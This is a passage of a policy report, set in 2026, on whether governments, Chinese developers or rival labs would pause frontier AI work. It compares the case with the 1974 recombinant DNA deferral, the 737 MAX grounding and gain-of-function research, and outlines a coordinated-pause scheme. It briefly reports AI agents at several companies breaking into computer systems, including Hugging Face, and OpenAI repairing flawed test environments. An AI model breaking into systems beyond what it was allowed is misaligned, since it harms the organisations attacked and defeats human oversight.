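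| | ChatGPT, 2023 | Grok, 2026 | Agent breaches, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Users whose data leaked, people whose data OpenAI used | Women and children in the pictures | Organisations, some of which had not noticed |
| Existing legal power | Privacy law | Laws on illegal images and online platforms | Consumer law, and the AI Act in the EU |
| Cheapest remedy | Notices and an age question | Disabling one kind of edit | Fixing test environments, at the cost of training time |
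| What governments restricted | One product | One product, then one use by all developers | Nothing so far |
| Grade | 1, or 3 if it delayed Bard | 5 for that use, in the EU | 1 |

The breaches differ on all three counts. The victims were organisations rather than individuals. Prosecutors would have known what to charge a person with for breaking into Hugging Face, but a model cannot be a defendant. Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when their systems do something that would be unlawful for a person. The remedy is also expensive, as OpenAI found when it had to stop training to repair its test environments.

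With only three cases, it is hard to tell which of the three factors matters most. The US government used export controls to bring about the Fable 5 shutdown without naming anyone the model had harmed, and the burden fell on one company. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power to restrict a general-purpose model since August but has responded to the breaches only by asking questions, perhaps because no European has been visibly hurt. Together these cases suggest that governments need legal power to act but do not always need victims, though without victims they need some other urgent reason, such as the national-security fears behind the Fable 5 directive.

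The breaches get a grade of 1 because the response has consisted of statements, inquiries and a voluntary accord. The grade could rise to 2 if the auditors the companies have promised find faults and the companies fix them. Uthmeier's request and the Sanders–Casar bill call for measures that would rate a 4 or 5, but neither has succeeded.

### Would a larger harm or a new Congress bring a stop?

The case for expecting more is that governments have moved quickly once all the conditions were in place. Italy acted 11 days after the data leak, and the EU's ban on intimate imagery was in force within seven months of the Grok scandal. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network and patients died, the victims would be identifiable, and the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts, if already passed, would provide the legal power to act. The public would probably support using it. In a poll by the Associated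 Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep it under human control.

A crisis could also overcome Trump's opposition, according to the head of policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, quoted by AsiaOne. He thinks the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", partly because Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that must pass every year. Vetoing one of those bills would hold up the military or the federal budget.

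Trump can veto any stand-alone bill until January 2029. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House than the 259 they are sure of, and 11 more in the Senate than they have. Most bills also need 60 votes to pass the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. The administration has opposed much milder rules than a pause. In February it told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

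The members of Congress who want a shutdown power mostly don't want a slowdown. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that on October 8 Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both backed a kill switch and rejected slowing development. Guthrie argued that China would not stop. They see the kill switch as a way to keep building safely. If the new Congress passes a kill switch, officials will find it easier to order a shutdown, and many members will feel they have dealt with the problem.

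Technology shares fell sharply on the Thursday after the election, partly on fears that Congress would slow AI down and partly on doubts about the cost of building it. Even after a larger harm, a law that paused development would cost investors far more, and they would lobby against it. The companies would probably offer a narrower fix for whatever had gone wrong, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat and xAI did with Grok, and legislators in a hurry would be tempted to accept it.

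The case against expecting governments to act seems stronger on AI development than on anything else. Hearings are close to certain in 2027, and audits or compulsory incident reports are plausible, especially if enough Republicans support a version of the FRONTIER Act. States may move sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah's Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, won a state Senate seat this year and plans to bring the bill back. But a pause on training would require dozens of Republicans to defy Trump on an issue where even the Kill Switch Act's author agrees with him.

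## Whether Chinese developers would stop if American ones did

Brett Guthrie's reason for rejecting a slowdown, that China would not stop, is the usual American objection to any pause. People who make this objection argue that if the United States held back and China kept going, an authoritarian government could be the first to build the most powerful technology in history. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

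The objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed on their own. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a different view, in which China is like a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that is right, a slowdown by American developers would also slow Chinese ones.

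### How much Chinese developers gain by following

In December 2026 an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, considered what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. The article concluded that the American lead would mostly survive, and that the United States could therefore regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

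ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind the best American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs could not follow American models. It draws on two sources. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

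Distillation is only one way of following, so the author prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Chinese labs also gain in other ways:

- They can adopt methods that American labs have already proved to work, without paying for the failed experiments.
- They can buy training data and practice tasks months after American labs did, often far more cheaply.
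- They can learn from published research, gossip and stolen secrets.

Access to American chips, through smuggling or foreign data centres, also helps Chinese developers. A pause by American labs would not affect that access, since Nvidia could go on selling chips while OpenAI stopped training.

The seven-month figure is measured, but only from models on public sale. The 13-month figure is extrapolated from past trends, and the 6.5-month figure rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. The author thinks following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. The author also thinks the true gap is about two months wider than Epoch's, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Including those two months would put the gap without following above 15 months, so the published range, which leaves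 them out, is more cautious.

A DeepSeek experiment shows that distillation works. A small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, Hindustan Times reported. But both models were DeepSeek's, so the result doesn't show how much Chinese labs' progress depends on American models. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, which is better evidence of that dependence, though Anthropic is a competitor. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, says Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its design.

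Events in the autumn support the idea that Chinese developers' progress depends partly on following American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, and Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects them to find ways around the new barriers. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, then fell behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these measures, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, which may delay the model further. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. These accounts of delays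 come from anonymous sources, and the chip rule and the distillation measures arrived too close together to separate their effects.

### Other measures of the gap

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch estimated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. The article suggests the gap could reach nine months if distillation becomes much harder. On one widely used index of AI ability, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. But the index recently changed its method in ways that lowered the Chinese models' standing, so comparisons with earlier scores are unreliable.

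| Source | Gap in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers cited by Hindustan Times | 3–6 | General estimate, October 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 | Scores on dozens of tests |
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | About 7 | Release dates of public models |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 | Epoch's figure plus two months for unreleased models |
| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 | Projection if distillation becomes harder |
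| Amodei | 6–12 | His own judgment |

The estimates differ partly because some cover only the models American labs have released, while others try to include unreleased ones. Amodei's upper figure is the highest. He knows more than outsiders about his own company's unreleased models, but he also wants to show that America's lead is long enough to allow a short delay. Six to nine months seems a fair summary of the other estimates.

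### What would happen to the lead

ChinaTalk considers two ways American labs might hold back. In the first, they limit what goes into training, such as by using less computing power or restricting how much AI research they let AI do. The author expects this to shrink the lead a good deal but not erase it, because each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. If sixteen times as much computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months, or just under half of the measured lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose nearly all of it.

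In the second scenario, labs keep building at full speed but hold new models longer for testing before release. ChinaTalk thinks this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. If Chinese labs are seven months behind and American labs start holding every model for an extra six months, the size of the true gap depends on how much of those six months the Chinese labs lose.

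| Months Chinese labs lose | Gap to the best model inside American labs | Gap to the best American model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 0 | 7 months | 1 month |

ChinaTalk's own example resembles the top row. In the bottom row, Chinese labs gain nothing from following American ones. The American labs keep their seven-month lead in unreleased models, but customers can buy a Chinese model only a month behind the best American one on sale. The hold would still be safe for national security, but the American labs would lose business and want to end it.

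The first scenario depends more on how much Chinese labs rely on following American ones, because American labs would be developing their models more slowly. If Chinese labs do rely on following, they would slow down too, and the gap would shrink by less than the length of the delay; otherwise it would shrink by the full length. The main argument that they do is that they have less computing power. Anson Ho of Epoch argues that we have little reason to expect labs with few chips to find better methods faster than labs with many, and ChinaTalk agrees. On the other hand, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and DeepSeek has made important gains in efficiency.

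Cutting off distillation should widen the gap between American and Chinese labs, which gives American labs more time to pause. But a Chinese lab that has learned to work without American models will no longer slow down when American labs do, and some are already trying to work that way. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake.

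Neither of ChinaTalk's scenarios involves a halt. A lab that is 13 months behind with a sixteenth of the computing power could still improve as fast as the leader, as long as its computing power grew at the same rate. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would probably reach the same point in seven to fourteen months and then pass it. They would get there sooner if they could still learn from the American models on sale, though the new chip rule might slow them down. The analysis therefore supports a delay of up to some months, such as Anthropic's six weeks, much better than an open-ended stop.

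### What Chinese developers and officials did

No Chinese developer is known to have paused training or held back a model because OpenAI or Anthropic did. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang told Musk in June that China would have an equally capable model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and had added K3.1 Pro by November. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 late that month, while GLM-5.5 was delayed. The delays at Z.ai and the one Moonshot fears are unrelated to caution, so the Chinese developers rate a 0 on the scale of responses to the American pauses.

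Chinese commentary on Anthropic has been sceptical. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examined a June report in which Anthropic called for the leading labs to be able to slow down together. The analysis pointed out that Anthropic had filed for its stock-market listing three days before the report, released Fable 5 five days after it, and made no clear promise to slow its own work. Anthropic's later delay partly answers that complaint. The analysis also noted that some American commentators suspected a general pause would protect the companies already in front.

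Chinese President Xi Jinping has talked about the danger in general terms. At the White House in September he called for AI to stay "always under human control", and he repeated this when he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not propose a slowdown. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that, before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

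### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it.

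At the end of Xi's state visit on September 25, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, neither of which mentions limits on training, releases or anything else a developer does.

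On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave November 27 as the date of the next session. Neither government appears to have announced that the session settled either question, and there is no public record of either side using the channel.

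In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's trigger but fallen outside Chan's focus.

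Even if a channel worked well, China would learn that an American model had misbehaved, and Chinese developers would still decide what to do about it. The news could prompt a search like Anthropic's in July. But the Hugging Face breach was public, so Chinese labs could have searched their records for something similar without a channel. None is known to have reported doing so.

### What would make Chinese labs slow down

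If progress at the leading American labs slowed, Chinese labs would probably also slow somewhat for a few months, whether they wanted to or not. This would make it easier for American labs to stop together. If Chinese labs fall behind when they have nothing new to copy, they become more like the distant third developer in the earlier example, and OpenAI has less reason to fear stopping when Anthropic does.

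Chinese developers would stop by choice only if they or their government believed the danger applied to them too. An American shutdown over a fault in an American model is weak evidence of that, especially to people who suspect the shutdown is marketing. A serious incident involving a Chinese model would be much stronger evidence. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would not slow development. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download, so a lab that wanted to copy an American shutdown could stop making new models but couldn't take back those it had already released.

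An American stop of more than about a year would require an agreement with China, because by then Chinese labs could have caught up. The two governments are far from one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, and that China is close enough behind to believe it can still catch up. As long as it believes that, Beijing would see a mutual stop as a promise to stay in second place. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it went on imitating.

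## Recombinant DNA, the Boeing 737 MAX and gain-of-function research

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to stop anything in AI, but in other fields people in many countries have sometimes stopped the same activity within days or months of each other. In 1974 biologists around the world put off certain genetic experiments because eleven American scientists asked them to. In March 2019 regulators in dozens of countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days. By contrast, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued in several countries even after a pandemic that some people suspect began in a laboratory.

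### Paul Berg's decision and the 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They copied this recombinant DNA by putting it into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. If an altered strain escaped, it might pass its new genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned an experiment of this kind with a tumour virus and then given it up. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were planning the same thing and asking for the plasmids they needed, which are small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria and can carry new genes in. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His decision to stop on his own had not kept others from planning the same work, though some may not have known about it.

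In April 1974 Berg and a small committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and decided to ask everybody to stop. Their letter appeared in *Science* on July 26 and also in *Nature*. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them:

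- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked only that scientists think carefully before doing a larger group of experiments, which put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was only potential, that they had few data, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

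Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so "universally observed" means only that no violation is known.

The deferral lasted seven months. In February 1975 Berg, Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin brought about 150 scientists from several countries, along with some lawyers, to the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most agreed to resume work with stricter precautions for experiments of higher estimated risk, and to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on this approach, which are still a condition of its funding (NIH, 2026). The agency has proposed replacing them with a single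 policy covering all biohazards, and took comments on the proposal until October 19 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

Berg's private decision would score 0 on the response scale. The letter would score 4, because laboratories in many countries paused the research itself, the nearest equivalent to a training pause. The guidelines would come close to a 5, but they bound only NIH-supported institutions.

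### Why the deferral held

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, signed the letter. Other scientists were writing to Cohen's and Berg's circle for plasmids, so a biologist who wanted to ignore the letter's request might have had to get materials from someone who had signed it. Many of the laboratories also depended on NIH grants and could guess that the agency would disapprove of anyone who went ahead while it was writing the rules.

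Berg's committee also asked for a short and specific pause. A laboratory could do most of its other work while it waited, and it knew that a meeting would soon decide what came next. What the pause covered probably mattered more than its length, since the open letter of March 2023 asked AI developers for a pause about as long and no developer complied. That pause would have stopped the training of stronger models, which was the developers' main work. The best-known people who signed the letter also did not run the leading laboratories, whereas the members of Berg's committee were making the sacrifice they asked of others.

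Little money was at stake in 1974. A scientist who waited risked losing a discovery to somebody else, but had no product to withdraw and no investors to answer to. But in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs with the new technique. The following year, when several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, one at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. This breach came within three years of the 1974 deferral, which had no known violations, though one breach doesn't prove that the deferral would have failed if companies had already been competing.

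Historians have admired Asilomar less than scientists have. Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, among others, have criticised how narrowly the organisers defined the problem. The meeting dealt with laboratory safety and left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Most of the people deciding when the work could resume wanted to resume it. Critics also argue that by regulating themselves, scientists headed off stricter control by others. In 1977 members of Congress proposed several bills to extend the rules to private companies, but none passed.

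Berg's committee wanted a pause only long enough to design precautions, and everyone involved assumed adequate precautions were possible. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience with the technique grew and the feared accidents did not happen. AI developers who want a few months to improve their security, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, can fairly cite Asilomar as a precedent. People who think nobody knows how to make much stronger models safe are asking for something the biologists did not attempt.

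### The 737 MAX, country by country

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Until then, many MAX pilots had not known about the aircraft's MCAS system, according to Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019). This software could push the nose down without pilot input. Airlines kept flying the aircraft. On March 10, 2019, another MAX 8, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people.

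| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 | China grounded the aircraft first, and Indonesia followed |
| 12 | Australia, Malaysia, the European Union and others closed their airspace to it, while Canada and the United States declined to |
| 13 | Canada grounded it, then the United States |

American officials at first saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). Canada's transport minister called a grounding premature on March 12 and said he would fly on the aircraft himself, but he grounded it the next day. Southwest, United and American Airlines kept flying the MAX until the US government acted, although some passengers tried to change their flights or refused to board, according to The Conversation's *Boeing 737 Max air safety, market pressures and cockpit technology*. Cayman Airways, by contrast, parked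 both of its MAX aircraft, one of which had arrived the previous Thursday, according to Flightradar24's *Airlines and regulators ground 737 MAX in wake of Ethiopian Airlines crash*.

The grounding spread quickly because each regulator already had the legal power to order it and because the aircraft were the same everywhere, so whatever had gone wrong near Addis Ababa could go wrong in any other country. The European regulator acted without waiting for proof, citing similarities with the Lion Air data, its lack of direct access to the investigation, and how unusual it was for such a new aircraft to have two fatal accidents in less than six months. Each country that closed its airspace also put pressure on the others, whose airlines had fewer places to fly the aircraft and whose passengers had more reason to worry.

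The United States, where Boeing builds the aircraft and regulators had certified it, was among the last to ground it. This suggests a company's home government may be the slowest to act against its product, though the US government was the first to act against Claude Fable 5.

American regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. While the MAX was grounded, Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, kept selling the competing A320neo. The two companies had each delivered about 800 aircraft in 2018, but in 2019 Airbus delivered 863 and Boeing 380. Nobody suggested that Airbus should stop, since its aircraft did not have MCAS.

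The grounding therefore scores 0 for spread among manufacturers. It spread from one regulator to another, and the closest counterpart in AI is many countries banning one model. Three Asian countries' blocks on Grok in January 2026 were a small example. If a frontier model did something terrible and governments reacted as they did to the MAX, people in most countries would lose access to that model within days but keep access to its competitors.

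For one lab's shutdown to affect its rivals, regulators would have to believe that the rivals' models had the same fault. In aviation, investigators can usually identify the faulty part and check which aircraft have it. AI developers often can't trace misbehaviour to its cause, so they can't easily show that another model trained in a similar way is free of the problem. A regulator willing to act without knowing the cause, as the European aviation regulator partly did in 2019, could treat that uncertainty as a reason to suspend every comparable model. No regulator has yet done this with AI models, even after the similar breaches at four companies in 2026.

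Regulators can also suspend the certificate that a new kind of airliner needs to carry passengers, but most countries require no certificate to release an AI model. Fable 5 shows that a government can find another legal basis when it wants one, but every other government would have to find its own.

### Gain-of-function research before COVID

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Around 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. News of this caused alarm, and in January 2012 *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The 39 scientists who signed it, including Kawaoka,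 modelled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

Like the 1974 deferral, this pause was specific and affected few people. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reported that only four or five groups were involved. The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed their safety rules, and it lasted a year. When they ended it in January 2013, they wrote that scientists should not restart in countries, including the United States, that had not yet decided on conditions. Fouchier was the only researcher in the field who could announce that he would soon resume work, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. Science News quoted his answer to people who thought he should wait for the Americans: "If this had been the Netherlands, would the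 U.S. wait?"

The groups all kept to the pause while they had the same reason to wait, and it ended once some had permission to continue. Fouchier made the same argument that AI developers make about their competitors, though he had no revenue at stake.

On October 17, 2014, after federal laboratories in the United States had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples that year, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier to transmit among them through the air. It encouraged other researchers to pause voluntarily, but it had no power to make privately funded ones comply.

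Officials expected the funding pause to end within a year, but it lasted more than three. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the pause had affected 21 projects, 10 of which later got funding through exemptions. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review by a federal panel. Francis Collins, the NIH director, did not consider this a particularly significant change. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long warned about this research, called the review a small step forward but wanted the moratorium extended to private money.

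The pause affected at least one laboratory abroad, because Fouchier had American-approved projects on hold. But no other government is known to have introduced a matching pause, so the American pause scores 0 abroad.

### After the pandemic

COVID-19 killed millions of people, and scientists still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the response to the pandemic as evidence that even an enormous shock may not lead to restraint. They take no position on the virus's origin, but argue that even a small chance that risky research had killed millions should have been enough to ban the most dangerous kind. They add that a ban would have been a small sacrifice, because few people do this work and it has brought little benefit. Yet in August 2025 they wrote that gain-of-function research was continuing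 around the world "largely unfettered", and that political division might have made the problem harder to solve than before the pandemic.

They conceded in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it, and the American position has since become much stricter. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and suggested that such work might have caused the pandemic (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). A 2024 oversight policy had been due to take effect the next day (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Trump's order gave officials 120 days to replace it. They missed that deadline, frustrating critics of the research who spoke to Reason (2025).

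The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of one, if the results could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that only might produce such an outcome. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report any such research they do with non-federal money.

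According to a footnote in the policy, stopping this research at all American institutions would need a new law. The policy encourages other countries to stop but does not require them to. It gave agencies until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, and it is unclear whether they met either date. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

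### How good is the COVID analogy?

The new ban weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's example, though less than it may seem to. Trump was president in December 2017, when the NIH lifted the funding pause, and again in May 2025, when he imposed a broader one. The pandemic is the obvious reason for the difference, and he referred to it himself. So the pandemic did eventually lead the country that funds the most research of this kind to restrict it. But that took more than five years, and other governments have not followed. If the leading AI developers are only a few months apart, a response that takes five years would come after many generations of models.

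COVID is also a poor test of what a clear warning would do, because nobody has established how the pandemic began. If a laboratory caused it, that is an argument for banning gain-of-function research, but if the virus came from nature, defenders of the research can say the world needs more of it. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, had made that case in 2017, telling reporters that nature was "the ultimate bioterrorist". People who think a careful company must stay ahead in AI reason similarly, and a disaster caused by somebody else's model would probably strengthen their conviction.

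The 2014 accidents were tiny by comparison, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. But they happened in the government's own laboratories, no one disputed the facts, and a funding pause followed within months. This is one comparison between two very different events, but it suggests that a small incident with an obvious cause can lead a government to act faster than a catastrophe with a disputed cause. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search its own records, concerned a small incident with an obvious cause.

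Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that gain-of-function research should have been easy to halt, since a few specialist groups do it, mostly with public money, and very few people earn a living from it. If governments couldn't agree to halt it worldwide, they are unlikely to agree on a similar halt for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This seems right about a worldwide halt but is less persuasive about AI incidents in general. If a breach of a hospital's computers were traced to one company's agent, its cause would be much less open to dispute than the origin of COVID is.

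### Which features frontier AI shares

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 737 MAX, 2019 | Gain-of-function research | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to stop | A small number of laboratories | Airlines flying one aircraft | A few specialist groups | A handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Cost of stopping | Some delayed experiments | Billions of dollars, mostly for Boeing and airlines | Grants, and possibly useful knowledge | Much of a developer's income, or its lead |
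| Who could enforce a stop | Funders | Aviation regulators, by law | Funders, for work they pay for | Nobody over all developers |
| Whether rivals had the same problem | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, but hard to show |
| Harm by then | None known | 346 deaths | Millions of deaths, cause disputed | Break-ins to computer systems |
| Grade | 4, with a partial 5 later | 0 among manufacturers | 4 in 2012, 0 abroad after 2014 | Mostly 0 to 2 |

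Frontier AI most resembles recombinant DNA in that few people would have to agree to stop, and the feared risk has not yet caused a disaster. That makes the 1974 pause the most encouraging precedent for people who want AI companies to stop together. It also shows that people sometimes stop before serious harm occurs. But the biologists, like Amazon with facial recognition, gave up very little, and AI companies would give up far more.

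Of the three cases, only the 737 MAX grounding spread even though it cost companies billions. Regulators made the decision, and Boeing's main rival gained from it. For AI, the case is good evidence that governments can act together against one product at short notice, but no evidence that they would act against a whole industry.

The politics of gain-of-function research resemble those of AI. Its defenders say that it protects people from the danger it might cause, experts disagree about the size of the risk, and a country that stops alone may see the work continue elsewhere. But most of the researchers depend on public funders, which can end a project by refusing to pay for it, while AI developers rely on revenue and private investment. Nvidia, which supplies chips to many of them, is the closest they have to a common funder, but it earns more when they build more.

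## Agreements that would make rivals stop together

The biologists who put off their experiments in 1974 did so in response to the same letter. Frontier AI developers have no such arrangement. The most detailed proposal for one is the coordinated pause, under which all developers must pause if one of them has a failed test or an incident. In an assurance game, a lab that is willing to stop still has to guess whether its rival will, and a coordinated pause would commit both to stopping in advance.

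### How a coordinated pause would work

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes a five-step scheme.

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
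3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes once the models meet set safety conditions.

Besides pausing training, developers would stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on sale, and stop publishing related research. They would also have to stop offering frontier models for download, since they couldn't withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

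Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions open. They want a high threshold for failure because a pause is so intrusive, but the threshold must still cover the models that could do severe harm. They also don't define how alike two models must be to count as similar. If completing AISI's simulated network attack had counted as failure in April 2026, Anthropic would have had to stop developing Mythos Preview. OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-5.5 only if someone had judged the two models similar or had tested GPT-5.5 before its release.

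In the paper, a model's dangerous ability triggers the pause, but Alaga and Schuett say that much of the scheme could also work with alignment tests. With that extension, OpenAI's July 21 disclosure would have obliged Anthropic, Google and Meta to pause work on similar models at once. Anthropic paused some training only after it found breaches of its own.

### From public pressure to legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can hold a developer to it.

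| Version | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | A developer can simply carry on |
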